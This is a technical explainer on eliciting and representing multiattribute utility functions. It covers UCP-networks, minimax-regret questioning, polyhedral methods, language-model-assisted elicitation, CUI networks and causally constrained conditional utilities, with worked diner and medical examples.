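As with a CP-net, the sweep can fail when a constraint rules out combinations of levels. The program then has to treat the network as an ordinary set of overlapping tables.

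### Stopping before the last table

The program can also use the entries to calculate expected utility, and it may not need every table. Let εᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest entries in table i. Omitting table i can change the difference between two options' expected utilities by at most εᵢ. If one option leads all the others by at least the sum of εᵢ over the tables not yet used, it is the best choice and the program can stop.

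Suppose the diner is choosing among three restaurants without knowing what each will serve. Fish soup is worth 5, a matching wine 2 and a matching bread 1.

| Restaurant | Chance of fish soup | Soup points | Chance of a matching wine | Wine points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 90% | 4.5 | 60% | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Station | 60% | 3.0 | 80% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Market | 20% | 1.0 | Not needed | Not needed | 1.0 |

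After the soup table, the wine and bread can change the difference between two restaurants by at most 3 points. Market trails Harbour by 3.5, so the program drops Market. After the wine table, Harbour leads Station by 1.1 and the bread can change the difference by at most 1, so Harbour is the best choice. The program doesn't need to predict the bread at any restaurant.

This method works for any sum of tables. Boutilier and colleagues expected it to work especially well for UCP-networks, because attributes near the top tend to have the largest effect on utility. They suggested getting the probabilities from a Bayesian network, so that at each stage the program needs to consider only the attributes in the next table and whatever influences them. If a small loss is acceptable, the program can also stop once the largest possible loss falls below a set limit. They didn't measure how much time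 this saves, but listed testing it as a high priority.

### Separating the values from the weights

Asking someone for an entry such as 2 or 5 combines two questions, one about how the levels of an attribute compare and another about how much the attribute matters. The *normalized form* separates them. The analyst rescales each row so that its worst level has a local value v of 0 and its best has 1. The entry in the original table is then

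π × v + σ,

where π is the row's multiplicative trade-off weight and σ is its additive one.

Suppose the restaurant also serves rosé. With fish soup, the diner finds rosé as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of white wine and a 60 percent chance of red. The local values are therefore 1 for white, 0.4 for rosé and 0 for red. If π is 2 and σ is 0, the entries are 2, 0.8 and 0. The diner can compare rosé with the gamble without considering how important wine is compared with soup.

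The additive weight σ shifts a whole row up or down. When each attribute has at most one parent, the analyst can set every σ to zero by moving the constants into the parents' tables. With two parents, this isn't always possible. Susan might like her jacket and trousers to match, whatever the shirt. The analyst can record this by setting σ to 0.5 in the two rows of the shirt table where the jacket and trousers match. Neither the jacket table nor the trousers table could hold this bonus, because it depends on both garments.

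The normalized form has as many numbers as the original tables. For ten attributes with five levels each and at most one parent per attribute, the tables have up to 46 rows and 230 entries. The normalized form replaces those 230 entries with 138 local values between 0 and 1, 46 values of π and 46 of σ. Utility and the constraints imposed by domination are both linear in the weights, so it is practical to work with rough bounds on the weights instead of exact values.

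Boutilier and colleagues thought people could often supply the graph and the local values without much difficulty. Their 2001 paper reports no experiments and ends with a call for practical experience and empirical studies.

### What domination costs

The requirement that makes the sweep work also limits how important a child can be. Suppose a chain of attributes has five levels each, every step down a parent's ranking reverses the ranking of the child's levels, and within each child's table, every row runs from zero to the same maximum. Each of the four steps in the parent's table must then be larger than the child's range. The parent's range is therefore more than four times the child's, and in a chain of ten attributes, the first attribute's range is more than 4⁹ = 262,144 times the last one's.

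Hardly anyone's preferences are likely to be that lopsided. If each attribute has only two levels, each parent's range has to be just slightly larger than its child's, so a long chain is much more plausible.

A parent doesn't have to matter more than its child, though. Suppose fish soup is worth 0.5, and white wine is worth 3 with fish soup and 1 with vegetable soup, while red wine is worth 0 with either. Fish soup is better whichever wine is served, because switching to it never lowers the wine's utility. Soup therefore dominates wine even though wine matters more. The quicker test would wrongly reject this network because 0.5 is less than 3. Domination is hard to satisfy when a child's preference reverses, but it can be easy when only the strength of the preference changes.

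A person's numbers may fail the test because they made a mistake or because the graph doesn't match their preferences. If the second diner says fish soup is worth 1 and a matching wine 2, a program that requires a higher number for fish soup will produce a valid UCP-network that misrepresents the diner's preferences. The program should first ask which soup the diner would choose with red wine.

### Numbers without asking for them

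Domshlak and colleagues later used domination to assign numbers to a CP-net automatically. They give an attribute without children a weight of 1. For every other attribute, they multiply each child's weight by the child's number of levels and add the results. An outcome's penalty for an attribute is the attribute's weight times the number of places its level ranks below the best one, given the parents' levels. The outcome with the smaller total penalty ranks higher.

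Suppose all attributes have two levels, and A and B are parents of C, which is the parent of D. The weights are then 4 for A and B, 2 for C and 1 for D. These penalties preserve every preference that the CP-net implies. When the number of parents is limited, comparing two outcomes takes time proportional to the number of tables. The penalties were meant to let existing constraint solvers combine a customer's preferences with hard limits, such as incompatible components.

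The formula also ranks outcomes whose order the CP-net leaves undetermined, with no evidence for that ranking. Susan's jacket and trousers both get a weight of 2, so a black jacket with white trousers ties with a white jacket and black trousers when each outfit has the shirt she prefers with it, even though she prefers the black jacket. The penalties also can't be used to choose between lotteries, because they come only from rankings.

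*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) extends this approach to statements about which attribute is more important. It proves that certain sets of such statements always have a compact generalized additive value function. A program can use this function to show a customer the highest-ranked items in a database, and the customer either picks the best one shown or stops.

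### Tests with people and programs

Châtel, Truck and Malenfant (2010) wanted to use UCP-networks to choose web services, but found the numbers to be the main obstacle because they considered precise utilities hard to get from non-specialists. Their paper, *LCP-Nets*, keeps the conditional tables but replaces the numbers with words from "very low" to "very high", which a program converts into fuzzy sets. In their example, a user wants images from a security camera as fast as possible. Low resolution has a very high utility when bandwidth is low and a very low one when bandwidth is high.

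In *WCP-Nets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the related criticism that users find it difficult to choose a suitable utility function that also keeps the CP-net valid. Their alternative has users rate importance on a five-level scale, and adjusts the attribute weights when a user's choices conflict with them. They left UCP-networks out of their experiments, so the results don't show which method works better.

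Aydoğan and colleagues compared UCP-networks with CP-nets directly, using software agents that negotiate on a person's behalf. One agent had the person's UCP-network. Another had only the CP-net and estimated an outcome's utility from its *depth*, the length of the longest chain of improving flips from the worst outcome to that one. In *Heuristic-Based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2013), the agents negotiated over renting an apartment. The 2014 paper added negotiations over a holiday and a party, and a third agent that ranked outcomes at random. The last three columns show the average utility of the agreements, on a scale from 0 to 1.

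| Negotiation | Preferences | UCP-network | CP-net with depth | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 12 UCP-networks that the researchers generated | 0.88 | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Holiday | 10 students and academics | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Party | 3 UCP-networks that the researchers constructed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

For the holiday, using a UCP-network instead of depth raised utility by only 0.01 on average. The agent using depth also reached agreement faster, in an average of 24 rounds compared with 43. The difference in utility was larger in the worst cases. Over 1,000 negotiations, the lowest utility was 0.84 with a UCP-network and 0.74 with depth.

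These scores don't show how well either model represents people's preferences, because the researchers used each UCP-network both to guide one agent and to score all of them. If someone entered the wrong numbers, the agent that followed them would still appear to do well. The UCP-networks also had to agree with the corresponding CP-nets, which may partly explain why depth scored nearly as well.

The holiday study gives some evidence of how hard the networks are to write. Each participant described their preferences as both a CP-net and a UCP-network, over six attributes and 216 possible holidays. The software checked the utilities with the Minspan–Maxspan test and asked for new numbers if they failed. Aydoğan and colleagues observed that people had difficulty with the UCP-networks and were more comfortable with the CP-nets. They give no times, error rates or ratings, and all ten participants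 were students or faculty at two universities. Participants entered the numbers directly, so the study didn't test whether the normalized form is easier.

There is therefore little published evidence on UCP-networks. In a better test, people would build a network in the normalized form, and researchers would check its predictions against choices those people hadn't used to build it, including choices between lotteries.

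## Choosing well with few questions

Filling in every table of a UCP-network takes many answers, but most decisions need only some of them. A diner choosing between two restaurants that serve no bread doesn't have to say how much a matching bread is worth. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier points out that the utilities of impossible outcomes don't affect a decision, and that even relevant utilities may hardly affect its quality. A program can therefore ask a few questions, check whether the answers settle the choice, and ask more only if the likely improvement is worth the person's effort.

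### Regret with one unknown weight

Suppose a matching wine is worth 2 points to the first diner and the other wine 0. Fish soup is worth p points and vegetable soup 0, and the program knows only that p is between 2 and 10. The lower limit comes from domination, since fish soup must be worth at least as much as a matching wine. The diner has two options:

- Option A is fish soup with red wine for certain, which has a utility of p.
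- Option B is an even chance of fish soup with white wine or vegetable soup with red. Its expected utility is ½(p + 2) + ½ × 2 = p/2 + 2.

The *regret* of an option, for a given utility function, is the expected utility the person loses by taking it instead of the best option. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret over all the utility functions that fit what the person has said. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

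| p | Utility of A | Utility of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The maximum regret is 1 for A and 3 for B, so the rule picks A, and the diner can lose at most 1 point. If that is too much, the program can ask whether p exceeds 4. A is best if it does, and B is at least as good otherwise. Either answer reduces the minimax regret to zero, even though p could still be anywhere in a wide range.

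### Linear programs for many weights

Boutilier and colleagues apply the rule to UCP-networks in the normalized form. They assume that the person has already supplied the graph and the local values, so that only the trade-off weights are unknown. An option's expected utility is then a sum of weights multiplied by known numbers, and so is the difference between two options. The most that option b could gain over option a is

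max [EU(b, w) − EU(a, w)] over all w in C,

where w is a set of weights and C contains every set that the program hasn't ruled out. The limits on each weight, the domination requirements and the person's answers are all linear inequalities.

A *linear program* finds the maximum of a linear expression under linear inequalities. If C is bounded, the maximum occurs at one of its corners, just as the maximum regrets for soup occurred at p = 2 and p = 10. Thirty weights, each with only an upper and a lower limit, give more than a billion corners, but standard algorithms don't have to check them all. Finding every option's maximum regret takes one linear program for each ordered pair of options, or 380 for twenty options. An option's maximum regret is the largest result against any other option, or zero if no other option can beat it.

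Decision analysts had already used inequalities on the weights of additive functions to look for an option that was best under all weights that satisfied them. If they found none, they asked for more preferences. With minimax regret, the program can recommend an option at any stage and calculate the most that the person could lose by accepting it.

### Picking the next question

To choose a question, the program starts from a list of those that the person could reasonably answer, such as whether one weight is at least twice another or which of two options is better. For each question, it calculates the minimax regret after every possible answer. It then asks the question that guarantees the largest improvement, whatever the answer turns out to be. In the soup example, minimax regret starts at 1:

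| Question | Minimax regret if yes | Minimax regret if no | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does p exceed 3? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does p exceed 4? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does p exceed 6? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Asking whether p is above 6 would halve the range of p but would not guarantee any improvement, because the choice between A and B depends on whether p is above 4. The program stops when minimax regret is low enough or when no question's guaranteed improvement is large enough to justify asking it.

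Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is short-sighted. Suppose a familiar dinner is worth 5, and two unfamiliar ones are worth x and y, each somewhere between 0 and 6. The familiar dinner has the smallest maximum regret, 1. The program can ask whether x exceeds 5, whether y exceeds 5, or whether x exceeds y. None of these guarantees an improvement as a first question, so the program stops. Yet two questions would always settle the choice. The program could first ask whether x exceeds 5. If it does, the second question is whether x exceeds y, and if it doesn't, the second question is whether y exceeds 5.

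Looking several questions ahead would solve this problem but takes much more computation. Boutilier and colleagues also doubt that the worst possible answer is always the right basis for judging a question or deciding whether it is worth asking.

### Billions of possible cars

It is impossible to solve a linear program for every pair of cars that a customer could configure. Braziunas and Boutilier instead keep a short list of competing cars. Their program picks the car with the smallest maximum regret against that list, then searches all possible cars and utility functions for the combination that gives its pick the largest regret. It adds the car from that combination to the list and repeats the process until the search finds no regret larger than the maximum against the list.

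The next question is about the car the program has picked and its worst rival. The program finds the table entry whose uncertainty contributes most to the possible loss, and asks whether that entry is above or below the middle of its range. In the soup example, the program would ask about 6 first, and about 4 only if the diner answered no. This rule can take two questions when one would be enough, but the program doesn't have to work out the consequences of every possible answer.

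Braziunas and Boutilier tested six strategies on the car-rental model described earlier and on a list of apartments, using the canonical form for both:

| | Car rental | Apartment rental |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 8 |
| Available options | More than 60 billion combinations, less those that ten constraints exclude | 186 listed apartments |
| Groups of attributes | 13 | 5 |
| Numbers in the model | 378 | 156 |

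For car rental, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after about one question for every ten numbers in the model. Every strategy achieved this except the one limited to questions about which of two partial combinations was better. That strategy did well for about ten questions, then fell behind those that also used gambles. Finding the new best car after each answer took about a second, fast enough for a live conversation.

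These results are averages over 20 sets of randomly generated utilities. Real preferences may be easier to learn if they follow patterns that many people share, or harder if they don't fit the model.

### Using what other people want

Minimax regret gives unusual utility functions as much influence as common ones. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) instead start from a probability distribution over utility functions. They suggest estimating this distribution from databases that medical researchers have already collected.

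In their example, two prenatal tests could detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, as if they all had the same preferences. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about the risks of Down's syndrome and miscarriage. With more than 70 possible outcomes, a full interview about her utilities would take too long.

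The program picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, averaged over the distribution. It then chooses the question with the highest *value of information*, the average amount by which the answer would improve the decision. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current information falls below a set limit.

Suppose every value of p between 2 and 10 is equally likely. The average is 6, so A has an expected utility of 6 and B has 5. If the program asks whether p exceeds 4, the answer has a 25 percent chance of being no. If it is, p averages 3 and switching to B gains 0.5, so the value of the question is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Asking whether p exceeds 6 has no value, because a "no" leaves A and B tied. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable cut-off is always a level at which two strategies tie, so the program has to check only those levels.

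The distribution can also change the recommendation. If it puts p close to 3 for most diners, the program will start with B, while minimax regret still picks A. Starting with B is better for most diners but worse for someone with very unusual tastes.

Chajewska and Koller's *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) describes how to learn such a distribution over the separate parts of a utility function. An answer about one outcome also improves the estimates for other outcomes that share a part with it. Braziunas and Boutilier used this approach for overlapping tables in 2005. They also looked only one question ahead, because the best sequence of questions is very difficult to compute.

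### Cutting down a region of weights

Market researchers use a geometric method to estimate the weights in additive preferences. With three attributes whose weights add up to 1, two weights determine the third, so the possible weights form a flat region. When a customer is asked to choose between two products, a line across this region separates the weights that favour one product from those that favour the other, and the answer rules out one side. With more attributes, the region is a *polyhedron*, a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts it with a plane.

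Toubia and colleagues introduced this *polyhedral method* in the early 2000s. They look for two products whose cut passes through the middle of the region and roughly across its longest direction. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) observe in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that the method works well in practice but is not guaranteed to converge on the true weights, partly because successive cuts can be nearly parallel.

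Their own method chooses the cuts first and then constructs products that produce them. It finds the smallest ball that encloses the region and makes cuts through the ball's centre at right angles to one another. With N attributes, each round takes N − 1 questions and multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)).

This guarantees progress, but it can be slow. By their formula, every remaining set of weights will be within a tenth of the first ball's diameter of the true set after at most 14 questions for three attributes, 68 for five and 360 for ten. These are worst-case limits, and in the paper's experiments the new method converged about as well as the old one. Still, both methods search for all the weights, including those that don't affect the choice.

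In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to the utility curve for a single attribute such as money. They approximate the curve with straight segments and treat the rise over each segment as an unknown weight. Each question offers a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Because the approximation can put a cut in the wrong place, the program adds the amounts from each new question as points where segments meet. The method assumes that more is never worse, but it can be used without knowing where the curve bends.

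### When an answer is wrong

All of these methods treat each answer as a fixed constraint. Suppose p is 9, but the diner misunderstands the question and says it is below 4. The program rules out the true value, recommends B and reports zero regret, although the diner loses 2.5 points.

Chajewska and colleagues note that people make the most mistakes when they are close to indifferent. Such mistakes may do little harm here. If p is 4.2 and the diner says it is below 4, the program wrongly picks B, but the loss is only 0.1. A systematic bias can do more harm. If the program asks the diner to choose between A and B directly, the certainty effect may bias the diner towards A, because B is a gamble.

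Other researchers have changed the polyhedral method to allow for wrong answers. According to Wei and colleagues, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) let a limited number of past answers be mistaken, and Sauré and Vielma (2019) use each answer to update probabilities over the weights.

Allowing for mistakes can make a question worthless. Suppose all values of p are again equally likely, and the diner has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly whether p exceeds 4. After a "no", the probability that p is below 4 rises from 25 percent to

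(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57 percent.

B is better by an average of 0.5 if p is below 4, but A is better by an average of 1.5 if p is above 4, so A still has the higher expected utility after a "no", by about 0.36. A "no" would change the choice only if the diner's answers were more than 90 percent reliable. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of an AI agent's clarifying question as the expected gain from better decisions minus the burden of asking. By that definition, this question has a negative value.

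### Language models that answer or ask questions

Language models may reduce the burden by answering questions for people. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this for university courses. Students normally enter a value for each course in a form, with adjustments for courses that go well or badly together, and they often make mistakes. In the new method, a student also writes a paragraph about what they want, which a language model uses to answer about 300 questions on which of two schedules the student would prefer. A second program learns the student's values from the form and these answers, using a training rule that tolerates errors.

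In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3 percent compared with using the form alone. Having students answer 20 comparison questions themselves raised it by 14.2 percent. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, chose the right schedule 72 percent of the time when it had to go through the student's preferences step by step, but only 60 percent without those steps.

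Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values minimise the training error whenever more than half of the answers are right. That didn't guarantee good schedules. They replaced the language model with a simulated one that made random mistakes at a chosen rate:

| Correct answers | Change in value of schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

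The real model gained less at 72 percent than the simulated one did at 70 percent, which may mean that its mistakes followed a pattern. The students were also simulated, and a language model wrote each paragraph from a student's exact values, including which courses went together. Human students might leave out much of this, as people often do when they list their objectives.

A language model can also ask the questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of film viewers from the MovieLens dataset. They removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and had a large model write a question that would recover each piece. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to ask the matching question for each incomplete profile.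 The trained model asked about genres and decades first, and about directors and special effects later.

To test it, they gave the model up to ten questions to rebuild a profile from nothing, with another language model playing the viewer. They compared the rebuilt profiles with the originals using ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of overlapping wording that run from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. But these scores count every recovered detail equally, whether or not it would change the recommendation. A regret-based program would skip the question about directors if the same film ranked first whatever the answer.

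### Preferences that don't settle the question

A model that answers on someone's behalf should also recognise when that person's statements don't determine an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, asking each model each type of question 30 times. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

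One test gave four models a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If the ranking starts a, b, c, d, then a and c should beat b and d, because a beats b and c beats d. But the ranking doesn't determine whether a and d beat b and c. All four models were right whenever the ranking determined the answer. When it didn't, GPT-5.2 recognised this in 17 percent of cases and the others never did.

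The models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. Their answers usually didn't mention that this rule was an assumption. Lexicographic preference trees follow the same kind of rule.

Another test gave Claude a list of comparisons, such as "a is better than b", and asked about two items that a chain of comparisons might or might not link. On the largest lists, Claude never recognised when there was no chain. Adding "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option almost eliminated this error, but it also cut Claude's accuracy from 100 to 33 percent when a nine-step chain linked the items.

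Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but not the unjustified assumptions. In the bundle test, the models built their assumption into the code and got every undetermined case wrong. Their code lacked a short check. For two bundles of the same size, a program can sort each from best to worst and compare them item by item. If each bundle has the better item in at least one comparison, the program should ask the person.

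## Other graphs for utility functions, and revising them when causal beliefs change

Methods for choosing questions assume that someone already knows how a person's utility function splits into parts. Overlapping tables and UCP-networks both write the function as a sum of its parts, which doesn't fit everyone's preferences. Multiplication can represent some preferences that small sums can't, and a person's beliefs about cause and effect may also help find the parts.

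### Rescaling one table to get another

*CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) gives the utilities of someone who cares about health, wealth and whether they live in the city or the countryside. Each cell lists the utilities for being rich, having a medium income and being poor, in that order.

| Health | City | Countryside | How to get the countryside numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fitness | 12, 6, 3 | 10, 6, 4 | ⅔ × city + 2 |
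| Good | 8, 4, 2 | 6, 3, 1.5 | ¾ × city |
| Sick | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | city − 1 |

No sum of tables over pairs of attributes gives these numbers. In such a sum, only the table for wealth and location could make the city's advantage depend on wealth, so wealth would change that advantage by the same amount at every level of health. But at top fitness, the city is 2 points better for a rich person and 1 point worse for a poor one, a difference of 3. For a sick person, it is 1 point better whether they are rich or poor, so the difference is 0.

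The last column shows a different structure. With health fixed, moving to the countryside only rescales the utilities of wealth, so it doesn't affect choices between lotteries over wealth. At top fitness, this person prefers an even chance of being rich or poor to a medium income, both in the city (an expected utility of 7.5 against 6) and in the countryside (7 against 6). When sick, they are indifferent between the two options in both places.

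Wealth is therefore *conditionally utility independent* (CUI) of location given health. In general, Y is conditionally utility independent of X given Z if, for each fixed level of Z, the ranking of lotteries over Y doesn't depend on the level of X. This is equivalent to

u(x, y, z) = f(x, z) + g(x, z) × u(x⁰, y, z),

where x⁰ is a reference level of X and g is always positive. Here the reference level is the city. The condition holds in one direction only, because this person's preference between city and countryside does depend on wealth.

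The analyst needs only two levels of wealth to find f and g. At top fitness, going from poor to rich adds 9 points in the city and 6 in the countryside, so g is 6/9 = ⅔. The countryside utility for a poor person is 4, so f is 4 − ⅔ × 3 = 2. The utility of a medium income in the countryside must then be 2 + ⅔ × 6 = 6, so the analyst doesn't have to ask about it. With ten levels per attribute, this method takes 280 numbers instead of 1,000.

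### What an arrow means in a CUI network

A *CUI network* is an acyclic graph of attributes. For each attribute X, once X's parents and descendants are fixed, changing X never affects how the person ranks lotteries over the remaining attributes. In the example, the arrows run from wealth to health and from health to location. Health is location's only parent because fixing health is enough to stop location from affecting choices about wealth. In a CP-net, an attribute's parents are the attributes that affect the preference over it, so location would have both health and wealth as parents.

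Each attribute has two local functions, f and g, which depend only on its own level and its parents' levels. To calculate the utility of an outcome, a program lists the attributes with children before parents and works through

u = f₁ + g₁f₂ + g₁g₂f₃ + … + g₁g₂…gₙc,

where c is the utility of the outcome with every attribute at its reference level. Each step applies the rescaling formula to one attribute, sets that attribute to its reference level and moves on to the next.

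Engel and Wellman's larger example is a company choosing software to run auctions among its suppliers. The software has nine features, each graded from one to five, and many of them interact. Holding an auction in several stages makes one-to-one bargaining more useful, since bargaining often works best as the last stage. But having several stages can replace bidding on bundles of goods, because the company can auction the items one after another.

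Six of the features all interact with one another, so with five values per feature, an additive model based on Bacchus and Grove's graph would need a table with 5⁶ = 15,625 entries. In the CUI network, no function covers more than four features (625 combinations), and a further round of splitting cuts this to three (125). Engel and Wellman prove that with this extra splitting, a CUI network never needs larger tables than Bacchus and Grove's graph. But they decided which features were independent by reasoning about what each one does, and didn't test the result on buyers.

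The smaller tables make other steps harder. Each extra round of splitting can multiply the number of local functions. Finding the best outcome is fast if every attribute has at most one child, but in other networks the time can grow exponentially. Because the formula multiplies local functions, calculating an expected utility generally requires the joint probabilities of many attributes, as with the multiplicative form.

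### Utilities that follow the rules of probability

Engel also worked with Ronen Brafman on an additive model that is closer to a Bayesian network. Brafman and Engel (2009), in *Directional decomposition of multiattribute utility functions*, define the *marginal utility* of an attribute with the help of reference levels for the others. The *conditional utility* of x given y is what x adds when y is already in place:

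u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Suppose being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. With "sick" and "poor" as the reference levels, u(healthy) = 2 and u(wealthy) = 1. The conditional utilities are

u(wealthy | healthy) = 5 − 2 = 3 and u(healthy | wealthy) = 5 − 1 = 4.

Wealth adds 3 points for a healthy person but only 1 for a sick one, so health and wealth are not independent in this sense. They would be if having both were worth 3 points in total. Each is still utility independent of the other, because it has only two levels and the same one is always better. Independence based on conditional utility is therefore additive, which is stricter than the utility independence in CUI networks.

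Rearranging the definition gives an additive *chain rule*:

u(x, y, z) = u(z) + u(y | z) + u(x | y, z).

Conditional utilities also have a counterpart of Bayes' rule, u(x | y) = u(y | x) + u(x) − u(y). In the example, u(healthy | wealthy) = 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, as before. Probabilities follow the same rules with multiplication and division in place of addition and subtraction, so conditional utilities combine like logarithms of probabilities. For instance, log P(x | y) = log P(x, y) − log P(y).

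Independence carries over too. X is independent of Y given Z if u(x | y, z) = u(x | z) for all levels. Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, show that this relation obeys the *semi-graphoid axioms*, four rules that probabilistic independence also obeys:

1. *Symmetry*: if X is independent of Y given Z, then Y is independent of X given Z. Written out, the condition is u(x, y, z) + u(z) = u(x, z) + u(y, z), which stays the same when x and y trade places.
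2. *Decomposition*: if X is independent of Y and W together, it is independent of each alone. To get the result for Y, put W at its reference level.
3. *Weak union*: if X is independent of Y and W together given Z, it is independent of Y given W and Z. Both u(x | y, w, z) and u(x | w, z) equal u(x | z).
4. *Contraction*: if X is independent of Y given Z, and of W given Y and Z, it is independent of both together given Z. This is because u(x | w, y, z) = u(x | y, z) = u(x | z).

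Much of the theory of Bayesian networks uses only these axioms, so it also applies to utilities. Brafman and Engel adapt belief propagation, a standard algorithm that passes results between neighbouring nodes of a graph.

An earlier proposal, *Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham 2013, originally 1999), uses ratios instead of differences. In their example, having neither health nor wealth is worth 1, wealth alone 2, health alone 3 and both 6. Wealth doubles utility whether or not the person is healthy, so La Mura and Shoham count health and wealth as independent. Adding 10 to every number changes no choice between lotteries, but wealth then multiplies utility by 12/11 for a sick person and 16/13 for a healthy one. The ratios therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, subtraction is the only definition of conditional utility that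 avoids this problem.

### Causal beliefs as a constraint

All these graphs only record preferences, whereas Vassend wants causal beliefs to restrict those preferences. For example, a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache because they believe it relieves headaches. If they learn that it has no effect, its value to them should stop depending on whether they have a headache.

Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, distinguished two ways new information can change a utility. The value of serving John beef changes if he has had salmon mousse as a starter, which is a fact about the world, and also if he turns out to be a vegetarian, which is a fact about his preferences. Vassend's proposal concerns facts about the world, specifically about what causes what.

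The proposal uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Once an attribute's direct effects are fixed, the value it adds can depend only on its direct and indirect causes. Vassend calls this the *value Causal Markov Condition*. It reverses a standard condition on probabilities, which says that once an event's direct causes are fixed, its probability can depend only on its effects.

In the main example, a doctor may give a patient an antibiotic, which can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction. Relief and reaction both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's eventual welfare, and the stay also affects welfare. A separate risk factor makes a reaction more likely. The condition requires that

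u(antibiotic | relief, reaction, risk factor) = u(antibiotic | relief, reaction).

Once the doctor knows whether there will be a reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of the antibiotic. Before then, it can affect whether to prescribe the antibiotic, because the expected utility of prescribing depends on the probability of a reaction.

Because the condition makes an exception for causes, people who care about how a result came about can still satisfy it. An example is someone who judges an act by its motive, which is one of the act's causes.

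### Working back from the final effects

The chain rule splits the utility of an outcome into one term for each attribute. If the attributes are listed with causes first, the condition removes everything from each term except the attribute and its direct effects:

u(antibiotic, relief, reaction, stay, welfare) = u(welfare) + u(stay | welfare) + u(relief | stay, welfare) + u(reaction | stay, welfare) + u(antibiotic | relief, reaction).

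This is another generalized additive utility function, in which each group consists of an attribute and its direct effects. The analyst assesses the terms from the final effects back to the causes. Vassend gives these illustrative numbers:

| Step | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welfare | 100 if high, 0 if low |
| 2 | Stay, given welfare | −10 if long, 0 if short |
| 3 | Relief, given stay and welfare | 10 if symptoms improve, 0 if not |
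| 3 | Reaction, given stay and welfare | −30 if there is one, 0 if not |
| 4 | Antibiotic, given relief and reaction | 5 if given, with relief and no reaction |

A patient who takes the antibiotic, gets relief without a reaction, leaves hospital quickly and ends up with high welfare therefore has a utility of 100 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 5 = 115. An analyst who uses lotteries to assess the terms must ask further questions to put them all on a common scale.

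The order helps the analyst separate means from ends. The 10 points for relief measure its worth apart from its effects on the stay and on welfare. A pure means, such as a fast ambulance, has a term of zero once its effects are fixed, so the analyst can leave it out.

With five yes-or-no attributes, the method saves little work, because the terms have 30 entries and there are only 32 outcomes. But with twenty such attributes and at most two direct effects each, the terms have at most 160 entries, while there are more than a million outcomes.

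### Which terms to revise

Each term contains only an attribute and its direct effects, so a causal discovery affects only the attributes whose direct effects change:

| Change | Terms to add or revise | Terms to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital starts preventing adverse reactions | Antibiotic and risk factor | Welfare, stay and relief |
| The risk factor turns out not to cause reactions | Risk factor | All the others |
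| Orange juice and a medicine turn out to cause a side effect together | Add the side effect; revise juice and medicine | All the others |

In the first case, reactions no longer depend on the antibiotic or on the risk factor. The term for the antibiotic becomes u(antibiotic | relief), which Vassend sets at 2 if there is relief. The patient described above now has a utility of 100 + 0 + 10 + 2 = 112.

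These numbers are only an illustration, but they conflict with standard utility theory. The utility drops from 115 to 112 even though the patient has no reaction in either case and every other result is the same. In the standard theory, preventing reactions makes some outcomes more likely but doesn't change the utility of any complete outcome. If the preventive drug is unpleasant, it should have its own attribute. An analyst who takes this view would keep the antibiotic's value without a reaction at 5.

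The standard theory can also explain the headache pill. Suppose relief has a utility of 10 and swallowing the pill has a utility of -1. Someone who learns that the pill doesn't work stops expecting relief from it and so doesn't take it. Only the probability of relief from the pill has changed, while the utilities of relief and of swallowing a pill have stayed the same. This fits the traditional view that utilities simply represent whatever a person cares about, which Vassend sums up with the proverb that there is no arguing about taste.

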